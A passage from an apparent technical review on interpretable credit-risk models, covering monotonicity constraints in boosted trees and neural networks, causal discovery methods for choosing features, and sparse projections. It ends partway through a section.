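The direction of an effect is easiest to fix in boosted trees, because the main software libraries already offer this as an option. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Suppose a possible split in one tree divides borrowers at a loan-to-value ratio (LTV) of 80%, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of default below the threshold and 0.5 above it. If predicted risk is constrained not to fall as LTV rises, the software allows this split but would reject one with the two values reversed.

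That check alone isn't enough, because the tree might later split the low-LTV branch by credit score and give one of the new groups 0.7, more than some similar borrowers with a high LTV would get. To prevent this, the XGBoost library uses the midpoint of the original values, 0.3, as a ceiling for all values further down the low-LTV branch and a floor for those further down the high-LTV branch. Each tree's output then rises with LTV, and so does the sum of the outputs. LightGBM also restricts splits and bounds the values, according to Koklev, while CatBoost adjusts the values after each round of training.

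This guarantee holds for every possible borrower, including those unlike anyone in the data. But as Tan notes, a tree ensemble's predictions stay constant beyond the range of the training data. If no past loan had an LTV above 110%, the ensemble predicts the same risk for an LTV of 130% as for one slightly above 110%, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't distinguish risky loans from very risky ones.

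### Penalising wrong-signed slopes

For a neural network, the simplest method is to leave the architecture alone and add a penalty to the training loss. For an increasing effect, training minimises:

loss + λ × average of max(0, −∂f/∂xⱼ)²

A slope of +0.02 adds no penalty, while a slope of −0.02 adds 0.0004 before multiplication by λ. Chen and Ye start with λ at zero and raise it, retraining each time, until the penalty reaches zero. For pairwise comparisons, they add a similar penalty wherever the less serious feature has the steeper slope.

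The software can average the penalty only over chosen points. If these are the borrowers in the training data, the slope may still have the wrong sign between or beyond them. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, class such penalties as soft monotonicity for this reason. An additive network largely avoids the problem because each curve depends on one feature, so a fine grid can cover its whole range. For a network that mixes all its features, a grid of 100 values for each of 20 features would need 10⁴⁰ points. Designers can instead sample points at random and then run a separate program that searches for violations, but an exact search can take a very long time.

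Tan tested how well a training penalty enforces monotonicity on synthetic sequences in which true risk always rises with a borrower's exposure, such as credit use. Networks trained without constraints broke this rule in 38.5% to 40.4% of test pairs, and networks trained with the penalty broke it in 34.5% to 35.6%. Networks with monotonicity built into their architecture never broke it. Tan chose many of the pairs to provoke violations, so the rates could be much lower in ordinary use. Tan also used only one penalty weight. A heavier penalty might reduce violations while lowering accuracy somewhat, but it would still not guarantee monotonicity away from the points where it is applied.

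The choice of points matters for other soft constraints too. In *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026) penalise a network when the average effect of a feature departs from a known shape. In one test, they trained only on concrete samples up to 15 days old and predicted strength, which they expected to grow with the logarithm of age. Applying the penalty only at ages in the training data gave little or no lasting benefit on older concrete. Applying it at evenly spaced ages brought the error close to that of a model trained on samples of all ages. A lender that uses penalties should likewise apply them at scores and LTVs that are rare in its records, as well as at common ones.

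### Building the sign into a network's weights

If every weight in a network layer is zero or positive and the layer's activation function never decreases, raising an input can't lower any of the layer's outputs. In a network built entirely from such layers, raising a feature can't lower the prediction. Ordinary training methods still work if the network stores unrestricted numbers and uses their absolute values as weights. If the prediction should fall as a feature rises, as with credit score, the designer reverses the sign of that input.

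Some features need to stay unconstrained in the direction of their effect. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) summarises a method by Runje and Shankaranarayana for this case. Each feature gets a sign of +1, −1 or 0 in the first layer, where a feature with 0 may have weights of either sign. All later layers use only non-negative weights.

Non-negative weights limit the shapes a network can learn when it uses ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. ReLU is convex, which means that its slope never decreases. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex, and so is ReLU applied to a convex function. The network's output is therefore convex, however many units and layers it has. It can represent a risk that accelerates as payments get later, but not one that rises and then levels off. Tan gives log(1 + x) as an example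 of a curve that such a network can never match, since its best approximation is roughly a straight line.

A simpler example is min(x, 1), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there. A convex function can't lie above the straight line between two of its points. At x = 1, the line between the points at x = 0 and x = 2 has a height of 0.5, but min(x, 1) is 1, so no network with non-negative weights and only ReLU activations can produce it.

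The repair is to turn ReLU upside down and back to front. The reflected curve is r(z) = −ReLU(−z) = min(0, z), which rises up to zero and is flat from there on. It never falls, so it is safe to use with non-negative weights. Then:

min(x, 1) = 1 + r(x − 1)

At x = 0.4, r(−0.6) is −0.6 and the result is 0.4. At x = 3, r(2) is 0 and the result is 1. Both weights in the formula are +1, so the sign rule holds. Using ReLU in one layer and r in the next gives a ramp that is flat at both ends, and larger weights make the ramp steeper, so that it approaches a step.

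Steps are enough to build any increasing function. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and four layers, three of them hidden, can match any increasing function at any finite set of points. This holds if the activation functions never decrease and the side on which they flatten out alternates from one hidden layer to the next. ReLU flattens out on the left and r on the right, so ReLU, r, ReLU meets this condition. With enough units, such a network can approximate any continuous increasing function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Earlier work proved that four layers are also enough with hard on–off steps, but the slope of these steps is zero almost everywhere, so standard training methods cannot adjust the weights.

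The proof builds the network layer by layer. Take a finite set of loans, with each feature arranged so that higher means riskier, and rank them from the lowest target risk to the highest. If loan B has a higher target risk than loan A, B must be higher on at least one feature, or the target would not be increasing. A unit in the first layer can therefore draw a boundary with A on the low side and B on the high side. The second layer combines these boundaries, and the third produces regions that contain exactly the loans at or above a given rank. The output layer adds up steps:

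g(x) = b + Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − f(xⱼ₋₁)) × [1 if x is in region j, otherwise 0]

Here f(x₀) is the starting value b, which is no higher than the lowest target. Each step is zero or positive because the loans are in order of risk. For the third loan, the first three steps apply, and adding them to b gives exactly f(x₃).

Sartor and colleagues also found that plain ReLU is enough if all the weights are zero or negative. Negative weights reverse effects, but two reversals cancel out, so a network with an even number of layers is still increasing. For positive numbers a and b, the output of two such layers is −a × ReLU(−bx), which equals a × r(bx), where r is the reflection of ReLU. Across four layers, the effective curves automatically alternate between ReLU and its reflection, so the network can approximate any continuous increasing function, whereas the same network with non-negative weights can produce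 only convex ones.

A network that can represent a function may still fail to learn it. With non-positive weights, positive inputs and no added constants at the start of training, every unit in the first layer gets a negative total and ReLU turns it into zero. Training then has no slope to follow. Sartor and colleagues avoid this by letting each weight have either sign and choosing the curve accordingly:

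output = W⁺ ReLU(x) + W⁻ ReLU(−x) + b

W⁺ holds the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. As x rises, ReLU(−x) falls or stays at zero, and a negative weight turns the fall into a rise. On a loan default dataset, this design classified 65.4% of cases correctly, against 65.2% for a network with non-negative weights and S-shaped curves, the traditional way to avoid the convexity problem. The margin was larger for heart disease, at 94% against 89%. For a lender, the main advantage may be that this design's output can keep rising beyond the training data, while S-shaped curves limit how high it can go.

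Another approach uses maximums and minimums. The function min(x, 1) is already the minimum of two functions that never decrease. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proves a similar approximation result for a network that takes the minimum of several branches, each built from a maximum of weighted sums.

None of these guarantees makes a network readable. A lender would know that a higher credit score never raises the predicted risk, but would need a simpler architecture to see how much the risk falls.

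### The price in credit models

Koklev measured what sign constraints cost on five public credit datasets, using XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. The constrained and unconstrained models had the same training and test cases and the same range of settings to choose from. The price is the percentage of performance lost:

price in AUC = 100% × (AUC without constraints − AUC with constraints) / AUC without constraints

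If an unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.800, a 2.4% decrease would leave the constrained model with about 0.781. Koklev also measured the percentage increase in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment). Lower Brier scores are better. The first two percentage changes below are averages over the three libraries. The last column is from a separate test in which Koklev deliberately reversed the signs, using only XGBoost.

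| Dataset | Training cases | Features with a sign | AUC price | Brier price | AUC price, signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.2% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | 12.9% | about 3.7% |

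Lending Club is close to the best case. The dataset is very large, and the only constraints are that risk falls with income and credit score and rises with the debt-to-income ratio. An unconstrained model with that much data would probably learn these directions anyway. The test was also realistic, since the models trained on loans from 2007 to 2015 and predicted loans from 2017 and 2018.

The 12.9% for Polish Bankruptcy is much larger than the 2.4%, but it is a percentage of a small Brier score, because only 4.7% of these firms went bankrupt. A model that gave every firm a probability of 4.7% would have a Brier score of about 0.045, so for any model that beats this baseline, a 12.9% increase is less than 0.006. The increase is still a real loss. If the predicted probability for a firm that goes bankrupt drops from 0.6 to 0.4, its squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.36. The firm may keep nearly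 the same rank, in which case the AUC hardly changes.

Koklev suggests that the constraints may have harmed calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 10% of the firms with a predicted risk of 10% go bankrupt. But the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates risky firms from safe ones. The area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model picks out rare cases without too many false alarms, depends only on how the model ranks firms, and it fell by 13.6–16.4%. So at least part of the damage was a weaker ability to rank the bankrupt firms at the very top, which recalibrating the probabilities would not repair.

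Koklev attributes the large loss of AUC on Polish Bankruptcy to the number of constraints relative to the number of firms. Wrong signs may be another cause. Reversing all the signs multiplied the loss by about 100 on Give Me Some Credit, but only by 1.6 on Polish Bankruptcy. Koklev recommends reconsidering any constraints that reduce AUC about as much as reversed ones do, and the Polish Bankruptcy constraints come close. At least one of them has a coding problem. It requires risk to rise with the ratio of long-term debt to equity, but a firm that owes more than it owns has negative equity, and so a negative ratio. All else equal, the constraint makes the model rate that firm as at least as safe as one with no long-term debt.

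The results come from one split of each dataset, and German Credit has only 300 test cases, too few to show whether its constraints reduce accuracy. Tan objects to comparing constrained models with unconstrained ones at all. If regulators or managers would reject a model that breaks the rule, Tan argues, the unconstrained model was never an option, and it is more useful to compare different constrained models. Koklev's estimates of lost accuracy are still informative for a lender that has yet to decide which directions of effect to require.

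### When the experts are mistaken

If the expert has the direction wrong, the constraint usually flattens the curve instead of reversing it. Suppose four age bands with equal numbers of borrowers have default rates of 8%, 5%, 4% and 6%, and an expert insists that risk rises with age. The closest fit that meets this constraint gives the first three bands 5.7% each and the last one 6%. The model understates the risk of the youngest borrowers and overstates that of the middle-aged. The average over all borrowers is still right, so a check of total defaults would not reveal the problem.

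With many features, the error can be harder to find, because other features may make up for part of the lost effect. Koklev reversed every sign at once, which made the damage obvious, but a single wrong sign among forty might barely change the AUC. A better warning is a constrained curve that is flat where the unconstrained one had a clear slope. The designer can check each feature for this in the training data.

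When expert knowledge conflicts with the data, either may be wrong. Chen and Ye also tested their method on 299 patients with heart failure. In their unconstrained additive network, high blood pressure and diabetes predicted better survival, so they imposed the opposite signs. The AUC rose slightly, from 0.898 to 0.906. With so few patients, the original curves may have been noise. But low blood pressure is a recognised danger sign in heart failure, because a weak heart may be unable to keep the pressure up. The unconstrained network may therefore have found a real pattern in these patients that a rule about the general population would hide.

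Soft constraints work better when expert knowledge may be wrong, since strong evidence can outweigh a penalty. Claes and colleagues gave their networks inaccurate prior knowledge and found that the method still worked as long as the assumed shape was reasonably close to the truth. Even a vague shape helped a great deal outside the range of the training data. But if the data can outweigh the penalty, a regulator has no guarantee that the model will obey the constraint.

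Experts sometimes fix the direction of an effect as a matter of policy rather than prediction. Tan treats monotonicity as a commitment, so a model that violates it is unacceptable however accurate it is. For example, a lender might decide that paying later must never improve a borrower's score, even if borrowers four months late default less often than those three months late. The lender can use data to measure how much accuracy this rule sacrifices, but not to prove the rule wrong. If a constraint instead rests on a belief about how borrowers behave, the lender should test it again as new loans come in.

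## Using causal discovery to choose features

Experts who fix the direction of a feature's effect usually have a cause in mind, but the direction alone doesn't show whether the feature is a cause. Predicted risk can rise with a feature that causes default, results from it, or merely tends to accompany it. Sudjianto and Zhang therefore treat causal discovery as a separate basis for choosing features.

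A feature is a direct cause of default if changing it while holding every other variable in the graph fixed would change the chance of default. Designers like causes because their effects should persist when conditions change. If people default because they have lost their wages, job loss should also predict default in another region or year. Knowing the causes also helps lenders decide what to do, such as offering a payment holiday to borrowers who lose their jobs. A model restricted to causes would exclude accidental correlates, like the missing dates of birth in the child-welfare model.

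### Causes and the Markov blanket

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Suppose this is the true graph for a lender's borrowers:

job loss → default → collection calls ← billing errors

Job loss is a parent of default, and collection calls are a child of default. Billing errors also cause calls, because the lender chases people who have paid.

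The arrows determine which variables carry information about each other. Borrowers who lose their jobs get more calls, because more of them default. But among borrowers who have defaulted, knowing who lost a job doesn't help predict who gets calls, and the same is true among those who haven't. In other words, job loss and calls are conditionally independent given default.

Calls, by contrast, are a common effect of default and billing errors, which are independent in this graph but become associated among borrowers who get calls. Suppose 10% of borrowers default, 10% have a billing error, and the lender calls everyone with either problem and nobody else. Then 19% of borrowers get calls, and 53% of those have defaulted. If a called borrower has a billing error, the chance of default drops back to 10%, because the error already accounts for the call. If there is no billing error, the borrower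 must have defaulted.

So billing errors help detect default, even though they neither cause it nor result from it. The Markov blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children and the other parents of its children. Once the blanket is known, no other column adds information about the variable. The blanket of default contains all three other variables, but only job loss is a cause of default.

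A readable model built on the blanket could mislead a manager. Its curve for billing errors would slope downwards, because among borrowers with the same number of calls, those with errors are less likely to have defaulted. The curve would describe the data correctly, but making more billing errors would not prevent any defaults. Calls made after a default can't help forecast it, but the same pattern occurs in diagnosis, where doctors detect a disease from symptoms it has already caused.

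Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, measured how much the smallest blanket helps prediction. With unlimited data it can't help, since the full table contains the blanket. With limited data, every unnecessary column adds some noise. For a correctly specified linear regression with p features, n rows and normally distributed noise of variance σ², the expected squared error above the unavoidable minimum is:

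σ²p / (n − p − 1)

With 1,000 rows, estimating the coefficients of a regression on 400 features adds 0.67σ² to the expected squared prediction error, where σ² is the noise variance. Using only a Markov blanket of 20 features reduces this added error to 0.02σ². For a lender with 20 features and 100,000 loans, the added error is only 0.0002σ² even if the model keeps every feature.

On 3,450 simulated datasets with 40 to 1,000 features each, training on only the features in the true Markov blanket cut the median error of ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients but keeps every feature, by 35%. It cut the error by only 4% for XGBoost and 2% for the lasso, which already select features during training. When Wan and colleagues had to estimate the blanket from the data, most of the benefit disappeared. One estimation method finished in time on 9.4% of the datasets with 80 features and on none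 with 100. Two others stopped at 200 features, but the true blanket helped most on datasets with more than 200.

The estimators also tended to leave out too many features, which is a worse mistake than including too many. Collecting more rows shrinks the error from a useless extra feature, but it doesn't remove the error from a missing member of the Markov blanket.

### How the PC algorithm builds a graph

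The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, works out as much of the graph as it can from independence tests. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe the steps. With correct test results, they would run as follows for the lender's four variables:

1. Connect every pair of variables. This gives six edges without arrows.
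2. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent. Billing errors lose their edges to job loss and default.
3. Remove the edge between any two variables that are independent given a neighbouring variable, then given two neighbours, and so on. The edge between job loss and calls goes, because they are independent given default. This leaves a line: job loss – default – calls – billing errors.
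4. Look for common effects. Default and billing errors each have an edge to calls but not to each other, and they were independent before the algorithm took calls into account. That can happen only if calls are their common effect, so both arrows point to calls.
5. Extend the arrows. If an arrow points into a variable that also has an undirected edge to a third variable, and the outer two have no edge between them, the undirected edge must point onwards. Otherwise step 4 would have found another common effect.

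Step 5 changes nothing here because no arrow points into default, so the edge between job loss and default stays undirected. The same independences would hold if default caused job loss, so the algorithm cannot distinguish the two graphs. This is the edge that a designer looking for the causes of default most needs to orient.

If the lender knows that the job losses came before the defaults, the arrow must point from job loss to default. Adding another cause of default would also help. Suppose the lender adds large repair bills, which cause default but are unrelated to job loss. Job loss and repair bills are then independent and share default as a neighbour, so step 4 makes default their common effect and points both arrows to it.

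The algorithm works with any reliable test of conditional independence. *Statistical perspective on functional and causal neural connectomics* names Fisher's Z for normally distributed data and tests based on kernels or distances for other data. Fisher's Z uses the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains between two variables after allowing for others. For job loss (J) and calls (C) given default (D), it is:

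r(J, C given D) = (r_JC − r_JD × r_DC) / √((1 − r_JD²)(1 − r_DC²))

Suppose the lender records all three as amounts: months out of work, money overdue and number of calls. If the correlations are 0.5 between J and D, 0.6 between D and C, and 0.3 between J and C, the numerator is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0, and the edge goes. Real samples rarely give exactly zero, so the test converts r into a score that depends on the number of rows n and the number k of variables it allows for:

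z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − k − 3)

At the usual 5% level, the edge stays if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A partial correlation of 0.10 gives a z of 3.2 with 1,000 borrowers but only 0.98 with 100, so a small lender would drop a weak but real edge.

### Finding causes that hold across environments

Invariant causal prediction looks only for the direct causes of one outcome, and it needs data from several environments, such as regions, years or experiments. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, assume that one formula links the outcome Y to its direct causes in every environment e:

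Yᵉ = μ + Σⱼ γⱼXⱼᵉ + εᵉ, summing over the direct causes

The features may vary between environments in any way, but the coefficients γⱼ and the distribution of the noise ε must stay the same. The noise must also be independent of the causes.

The method tests every subset of the features to see whether a single formula could fit all environments. In the faster of two versions, Peters and colleagues fit one regression to the pooled data and take the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted outcomes. They compare the residuals in each environment with those in the rest, using a t-test for the averages and an F-test for the variances, and correct for the number of comparisons. A subset fails if the combined p-value is below a chosen level α, such as 0.05. The slower version leaves one environment out when fitting the regression, then checks whether its errors in that environment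 are larger than expected by chance. Both versions return only the features that appear in every subset that passes the test.

Suppose that a factory closes in region B, so more people there lose their jobs. The lender's office in region B also starts to call borrowers sooner than the office in region A. With enough data, the tests should come out like this:

| Subset of features | Result | Reason |
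|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Region B has more defaults |
| Billing errors | Fails | They do not account for the extra defaults |
| Job loss | Passes | Job loss has the same effect in both regions |
| Job loss and billing errors | Passes | Billing errors get a coefficient of zero |
| Any subset with collection calls | Fails | A call is weaker evidence of default in region B |

Job loss is the only feature in both passing subsets, so the method identifies it as a cause. The method also finds the correct causal direction, which the PC algorithm could not do with these variables.

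If S\* is the true set of direct causes and Ŝ is the reported set, the guarantee is:

P(Ŝ ⊆ S\*) ≥ 1 − α

The true set of causes passes the test with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever it passes, every reported feature belongs to it, because reported features appear in every subset that passes. With α at 0.05, the chance of reporting any false cause is therefore at most 5%.

The method may still miss real causes. If job loss were equally common in both regions, the default rates would match, the empty subset would pass and the method would identify no causes. It also identifies none with only one environment. More varied environments allow it to find more causes, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed between them. But with 20 features, a full search covers more than a million subsets.

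### When the assumptions fail

Both methods can go wrong if an unmeasured variable affects a feature and the outcome. For example, a local recession might cause defaults and also raise loan-to-value ratios by lowering property values. The PC algorithm would then connect the ratio to default even if neither affected the other. A related algorithm, FCI, allows for hidden common causes and can sometimes show that one must exist, but it leaves more edges undecided. In invariant causal prediction, even the true causes may fail the test if the environment affects default directly, for example because one region suspends repayments by law. If every subset fails, the designer should suspect a problem like this.

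The PC algorithm also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent only when the graph implies it. Suppose job loss raises the amount overdue by 0.3 units but also triggers an insurance payout of 0.6 units, and each unit of payout lowers the amount overdue by 0.5. The two effects cancel, so job loss and default look independent, and step 2 removes a real cause. A warning sign is that an undisputed cause has no edge in the graph. The guarantee of invariant causal prediction does not depend on faithfulness.

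Small samples cause wrong test results, and the tutorial *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that one wrong test can affect the whole graph. For example, if chance makes billing errors look unrelated to calls, the algorithm removes the edge between them, step 4 finds no common effect, and the arrow from default to calls disappears too. The tutorial also warns that the result can depend on the order of the columns. A variant called PC-stable reduces this dependence: for each number of conditioning variables, it runs all the tests before it removes any edges. A designer can also shuffle the columns or resample the rows, run the algorithm again, and distrust any edge that appears in only some of the runs.

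Success on simulated data doesn't guarantee success on loan data either. In a typical simulation where A causes B, B = wA + noise, so the variance of B is w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise. Variance therefore tends to increase from cause to effect. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) used this pattern in a deliberately crude method that sorts the columns by increasing variance and regresses each one on those before it. On simulated data, the method matched two leading algorithms, NOTEARS and GOLEM.

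In the simulations, variance rose along more than 94% of causal paths on average. In a real dataset on proteins, the figure was 57%, close to the 50% expected by chance. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM did far worse once Reisach and colleagues rescaled every column to have the same variance. A lender using such an algorithm could reverse a causal arrow by recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. The PC algorithm avoids this problem because it uses correlations, which don't depend on units.

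### Asking a language model for the arrows

Language models did well in early tests of supplying the causal directions that data leave open, but Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, suspected that the models had memorised the answers. Given only the names of a dataset and its variables, a language model reproduced every arrow in three small, well-known graphs, but none of the arrows in four graphs published after its training data ended.

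They then scored a method in which a language model builds the graph step by step. The F1 score is 1 if the proposed arrows match the reference graph exactly, and it falls with each missing or extra arrow. The method scored 0.93 on Asia, a textbook graph about lung disease, and 0.54 on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease. Starting the PC algorithm from the language model's graph raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

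Five experts drew the Alzheimer's graph, disagreed substantially and kept the arrows that at least two of them supported, so a low score partly reflects the experts' uncertainty. The language models were also several generations old. Newer ones may reason better, but their training data may also have included these graphs. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) reports that gpt-5-nano could reproduce the Asia graph from memory almost perfectly, and four other graphs barely or not at all.

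The position paper *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models may help speed up the search for a causal graph but should not decide on any of its arrows. The Alzheimer's result doesn't require a rule that strict, since the model's suggestions improved the graph. A lender could ask a language model to suggest arrows and possible hidden causes, then check each suggestion against dates and data.

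### Testing causal features in new domains

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features give stable predictions across domains, using 16 real tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models in some domains and tested them in another. In the diabetes task, for example, the domains were racial groups.

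They consulted research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort the features. "Causal" features almost certainly affect the outcome, with little chance that the outcome affects them. "Arguably causal" features include these and any others that plausibly affect it. For diabetes, education and past smoking counted as causal. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain. The number of features varied widely:

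| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

In all 16 tasks, models with all the features were the most accurate in both the original and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less between domains than the causal models' accuracy did. The causal models had a smaller drop only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Five tasks included known effects of the outcome, such as high blood pressure for diabetes. Adding these effects to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five.

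Causal discovery algorithms did no better than the experts. The PC algorithm returned causes in only 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14, and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. PC classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though it is more plausibly a result.

The strict causal sets' poor results are unsurprising, since five features can't be expected to match 7,491. The larger, arguably causal sets are a fairer test, and they came much closer. In 15 of the 16 tasks, their drop in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full set, but they never beat it. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets per task, and almost none did better than the full set. The exceptions were all in a task about whether students answer a question correctly, and they all left out the skill that the question tested, which is one of the clearest causes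 in the study.

### Why the other features helped

These results are consistent with the theory behind causal features, as Nastl and Hardt acknowledge. In that theory, causal features give the smallest worst-case error when features can change by any amount, but the domains in these datasets probably differ far less than that.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps. Many features labelled causal, including birthplace and race in the income task, were among those whose relationship to the outcome had changed most, while for many non-causal features it had hardly changed. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that hidden common causes interfered, so the assumptions of the theory did not hold. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a lender's own experts would have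 to label features in the same way and could make the same mistakes.

Machlanski and colleagues also built a case in which causal features win. In a simplified version with one non-causal feature r, the outcome is:

y = ax + s × br + noise

Here x is the cause, and s is 1 in training. When s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won. When s changed to −1, so that the relationship with r reversed, the model with x alone won. If x and r are independent, r and the noise have a variance of 1, and training data are plentiful, the expected squared errors are:

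all features: 1 + (1 − s)²b²
x alone: 1 + s²b²

The two are equal at s = 0.5, so in this setting dropping r helps only if its relationship with the outcome loses more than half its strength.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) offer another explanation in *When Shift Happens*, arguing that non-causal features can stand in for variables missing from the data. For instance, a sudden rise in credit card applications may not cause mortgage defaults, but it can reveal a local recession that does. In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature within every environment, but a model trained on the pooled data learned that it fell, because a hidden cause differed between environments. Adding a feature that carried information about the hidden cause improved predictions in new environments.

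Some studies report gains from causal selection. In a simulated example in *Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023), a causally constrained model had larger errors on familiar data but smaller errors after the correlations among features changed. *Bridging the Gap Between Data-Driven And Theory-Driven Modelling* (2024) cites work on Pacific cyclones in which causally selected features generalised better to unseen storms than features chosen in other ways. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) applied the invariance idea to short rule-based models. These found more causal features than the ordinary version on four of six real datasets, with no drastic difference in accuracy, so a designer may be able to build a small, readable model from causal features without losing much accuracy.

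A lender that enters a new region will often have a few loans from it, and can use them to choose among sets of features that might be stable. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust et al., 2026) studies this choice for linear regression. The lender trains one candidate model on each set, using its many old loans, and compares the candidates on the new ones. The comparison works reliably only if the best candidate's expected squared error is lower than the others' by more than roughly log(number of candidates) / (number of new loans). If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can reliably pick the best candidate. Halving the gap therefore doubles the number of new loans required. Larger changes between regions tend to widen the gap, and that is when causal knowledge is most useful.

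### Keeping or dropping a non-causal feature

For prediction alone, a lender should usually start with every feature that passed the earlier checks on meaning and timing, and drop a non-causal feature only if there is a specific reason to expect its relationship with the outcome to weaken badly or reverse. For example, a planned change in how the collections office works would mean that past calls no longer mean the same thing. The lender can test the decision by training models with and without the non-causal features on older loans, then comparing them on a later year or a region left out of training. If the non-causal features still improve predictions there, removing them would only discard useful information.

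Causes matter more when people will act on the model's explanations, but even the curve for a true cause can mislead. Suppose that job loss leads to default only because people run out of savings. In a model with both features, the curve for job loss would be flat, because it shows the effect of losing a job while savings stay the same. A manager might conclude that helping unemployed borrowers is pointless. To estimate what a payment holiday would achieve, the lender would have to leave savings out of the model and account for anything that affects both job loss and default, or offer the holiday to a random group of borrowers and count the defaults.

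## Combining features through sparse projections

Even when a lender has good reasons to keep every feature, some features may affect default only in combination. A heatmap can show the joint effect of two features, but nobody can plot the joint effect of five. Sparse projection combines several features into one that people can plot, which is why Sudjianto and Zhang include it among their criteria for choosing features.

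A model can give each combination of features its own term instead of using projections, but twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. In *Projected Neural Additive Models as Universal Approximators*, Phan, Clayton and colleagues (2026) prefer projections when interactions involve many features or when nobody knows in advance which features interact. They consider explicit pairwise terms easier to interpret when a few simple interactions dominate.

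### Weighted sums, ridge functions and index models

In symbols, a projection, or weighted sum of features, is:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

In a sparse projection, most of the weights are zero. Suppose a lender combines LTV, which averages 75% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the debt-to-income ratio (DTI), which averages 35% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The lender standardizes both and weights LTV by 0.8 and DTI by 0.6. A borrower with an LTV of 90% and a DTI of 45% is one standard deviation above average on each, so z is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

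A ridge function applies a one-dimensional curve h to a projection z. As *Kolmogorov GAM Networks are all you need!* (2025) notes, the function stays constant in every direction at right angles to the weights. Its graph therefore looks like a long ridge with the same cross-section throughout, which gives the function its name. Suppose the weights are 0.8 on standardized LTV and 0.6 on standardized DTI. If one borrower's LTV is 0.6 higher than another's and their DTI is 0.8 lower, z differs by 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, so both borrowers get the same contribution. The weights therefore determine how much a change in one feature offsets a change in another.

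A single-index model has one ridge function, and some decision trees use such a model in each leaf. An additive index model, also called projection pursuit regression, adds up several:

log-odds of default = μ + h₁(z₁) + h₂(z₂) + … + hₖ(zₖ)

Each z has its own weights. If every h were the same fixed curve, such as ReLU, this would be an ordinary neural network with one hidden layer. Phan and colleagues prove in three steps that, with enough terms, the additive index model is a universal approximator. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, any polynomial equals a sum of one-dimensional polynomials applied to projections, and a small neural network can approximate each one-dimensional polynomial.

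They also show how many projections this may take. For a function of N features with s continuous derivatives, M projections can bring the error down to a multiple of:

M^(−s/(N−1))

When s = 2, halving this error bound takes twice as many projections with three features and about 724 times as many with twenty. No sum of ridge functions achieves a better rate for all functions of that smoothness, though a particular function, such as a lender's default risk, may need only a few projections.

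### A product as two ridge functions

The simplest interaction is a product of two features, and two ridge functions can reproduce it exactly:

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

The first projection is z = x₁ + x₂, with the curve z²/4. The second is z = x₁ − x₂, with the curve −z²/4. Together, the two curves add up to the product x₁x₂. For example, when x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, they contribute 16 and −1, which add up to 15. Adding separate curves for x₁ and x₂ can't produce this product or any other pairwise interaction.

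Vaughan, Sudjianto and colleagues (2018) built a neural network with this structure in *Explainable Neural Networks based on Additive Index Models*. Its first layer computes the projections. Each projection feeds its own small subnetwork, which learns the curve, and the last layer adds up the curves. An L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, encourages the network to use few features per projection and few curves.

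They tested the network on simulated data with six features, one of them irrelevant:

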